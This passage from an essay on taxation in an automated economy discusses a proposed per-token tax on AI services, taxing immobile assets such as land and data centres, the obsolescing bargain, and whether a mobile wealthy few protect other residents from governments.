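Irwin and colleagues summarise Korinek and Lockwood as dividing the transition into two stages. In the first, work earns a falling share of income but people still do most of the consuming, so governments can rely on consumption taxes. In the second, AI systems both produce and use up resources, for example to build more AI systems. Taxes on human spending would then miss most of the economy, and governments would have to decide how much of the AI capital to take for people and how much to leave to grow.

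Irwin and colleagues propose a tax for the earlier stage. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The tax would add a percentage to that price when someone buys an AI service for final use. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that sold a million dollars' worth of tokens in Kenya would owe the Kenyan government $100,000, even if the company and its computers were in the United States. Moving the data centre or the owner would not reduce the tax.

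The tax would exempt businesses that use AI to make other products, to avoid discouraging investment, and people who run a model on their own computers might escape it. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the number of tokens sold, but some AI developers are also cloud companies and would be checking their own sales. Revenue would also depend on customers having money to spend.

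The companies' home government could object as well. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. None of the companies needed to leave Canada. A small country might design a tax that capital cannot escape and still have to withdraw it under pressure from a larger country.

### Assets that cannot leave

Owners can move more easily than their companies' buildings. Boll and colleagues point out that if a billionaire leaves California, the state still collects property tax on his mansion and his company's data centres. It also taxes corporations based on their sales to customers in the state, so Tesla's bill there does not depend on whether Elon Musk lives in California or Texas.

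Suppose the machines in a country of ten million people earn 250 billion a year. The government takes 40 per cent, or 100 billion, and pays each resident 10,000. A neighbouring country then cuts its tax to 25 per cent. If every machine could move there at no cost, the government would have to match the lower rate, and the payment would fall to 6,250. If machines earning 100 billion of the total, such as power stations or mines, could not move, the government could keep taxing those at 40 per cent.

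| | Revenue (billions a year) | Payment to each resident |
|---|---|---|
| No capital can leave | 100 | 10,000 |
| All capital can leave | 62.5 | 6,250 |
| Capital earning 150 billion can leave | 77.5 | 7,750 |

The government could restore the full 10,000 by taxing the immovable machines at 62.5 per cent. But investors would then be reluctant to build the next power station there. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this problem the obsolescing bargain. A company can choose among many countries before it builds a mine, so governments offer it good terms. Once the company has built the mine, the government can demand more. Many oil-producing countries did so in the 1970s.

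A finished data centre puts its owner in a similar position, but not for as long. Much of its cost is in chips that become outdated within a few years, so an owner who disliked a new tax could run the old chips until they were worthless and put their replacements elsewhere. The company could also delete its model files or stop updating them. The building and its power supply would remain, but they might be worth much less without new chips.

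Land cannot leave, and nobody has to be persuaded to produce it. The economists Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz showed in 1981 what this means for competition between governments. In their model, residents can move freely among many towns, as in Tiebout's, but the towns' boundaries are fixed. They found that free movement alone would not stop town governments from taking more than they needed, because governments could still capture part of the value of land.

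Suppose a family pays 12,000 a year in rent and 3,000 in tax for services worth 3,000. The town raises the tax to 5,000 and wastes the extra money. Families will leave unless their total cost stays at 15,000, so landlords have to cut the rent to 10,000. The families are then no worse off and have no reason to leave. The landlords lose 2,000 a year per house, and they cannot avoid the loss by selling, because buyers will pay less for a house that earns less rent. The town can only take so much, because owners will stop repairing and building houses if rents fall too low.

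In an automated economy, this result means that a government could tax land, minerals and electricity to pay its people without driving capital away, which would remove an excuse for cutting their payments. But a government that could live on those taxes would need neither its people nor the owners of mobile capital, much like the ruler of an oil state. Even a billionaire could then protect himself only by moving his money abroad, and his leaving would not make the government treat anyone else better.

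### Whether a mobile few protect everyone else

In *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty*, the American economist James Buchanan (1996) argued for federations in which the central government guarantees free movement and trade and leaves most other matters to the states. He reasoned that state politicians could not stray far from efficient taxing and spending because some people and businesses would leave. Even citizens who would never think of moving would benefit from the "acknowledged existence of those few citizens" who might.

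If one customer in ten compares prices, a shop that charges everyone the same has to keep its prices low enough to satisfy that customer, and the other nine benefit without any effort. This protection depends on the shop being unable to tell its customers apart and on all of them wanting low prices.

Governments can often tell mobile people from the rest. Denmark lowered taxes for highly paid foreigners but not for Danes. Switzerland, where many of the rich Norwegians settled, offers some wealthy foreigners special tax treatment. Norway's commission proposed exempting short-term residents, but not lifelong residents, from the exit tax. In each case, the government could attract or keep mobile people without improving anything for the rest. Clark and colleagues found that people who cannot leave may benefit when a government does not know who can. Detailed tax records reduce that uncertainty.

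Mobile and immobile people sometimes want the same things, such as honest courts and safe streets. An engineer who threatens to emigrate over a rise in income tax may also spare a nurse who would never leave from the same rise. But in the example of the neighbouring country's tax cut, the owners gained from being able to move their machines, while every resident who lived on public payments lost between 2,250 and 3,750 a year. In an economy where a few people owned the machines and the rest lived on taxes from them, the mobile few would be competing with everyone else for the same income.

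Owners and other people would still share some interests. Owners want courts that enforce contracts and officials who do not take bribes, and a court that protects a billionaire from arbitrary seizure could protect a pensioner too. But owners would have less reason to press for what other people mainly needed, such as hospitals and a decent allowance, and might even support a government that cut the allowance to keep taxes low.

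The Californian vote offers some evidence that people with little wealth may still side with the owners. Most of those who voted against the billionaire tax were not billionaires, and some presumably feared losing the income tax that pays for schools and clinics. The result does not show whether they were right about their interests or whether the $333 million campaign persuaded them to vote against those interests.

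Buchanan also wanted local communities to look after welfare, because he thought people cared more about their neighbours than about strangers. But the smaller the community, the easier it is for the people who fund welfare to leave, so local welfare would depend on their willingness to stay and pay. If Norway left its wealth tax entirely to its municipalities, many of the richest taxpayers could avoid it by buying a house in a place like Bø.

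Buchanan's claim would be stronger if most people owned some capital and could move it as easily as billionaires can. A family with a few shares would then benefit directly when large owners deterred the government from seizing shares, as long as the same law applied to both. California is far from that situation. Boll and colleagues report that its 250 billionaires hold about $2.3 trillion, and that four of them hold two-fifths of it. A government can also easily write a tax law that treats large and small owners differently, as the Californian tax would have done by sparing anyone with less than $1 billion.
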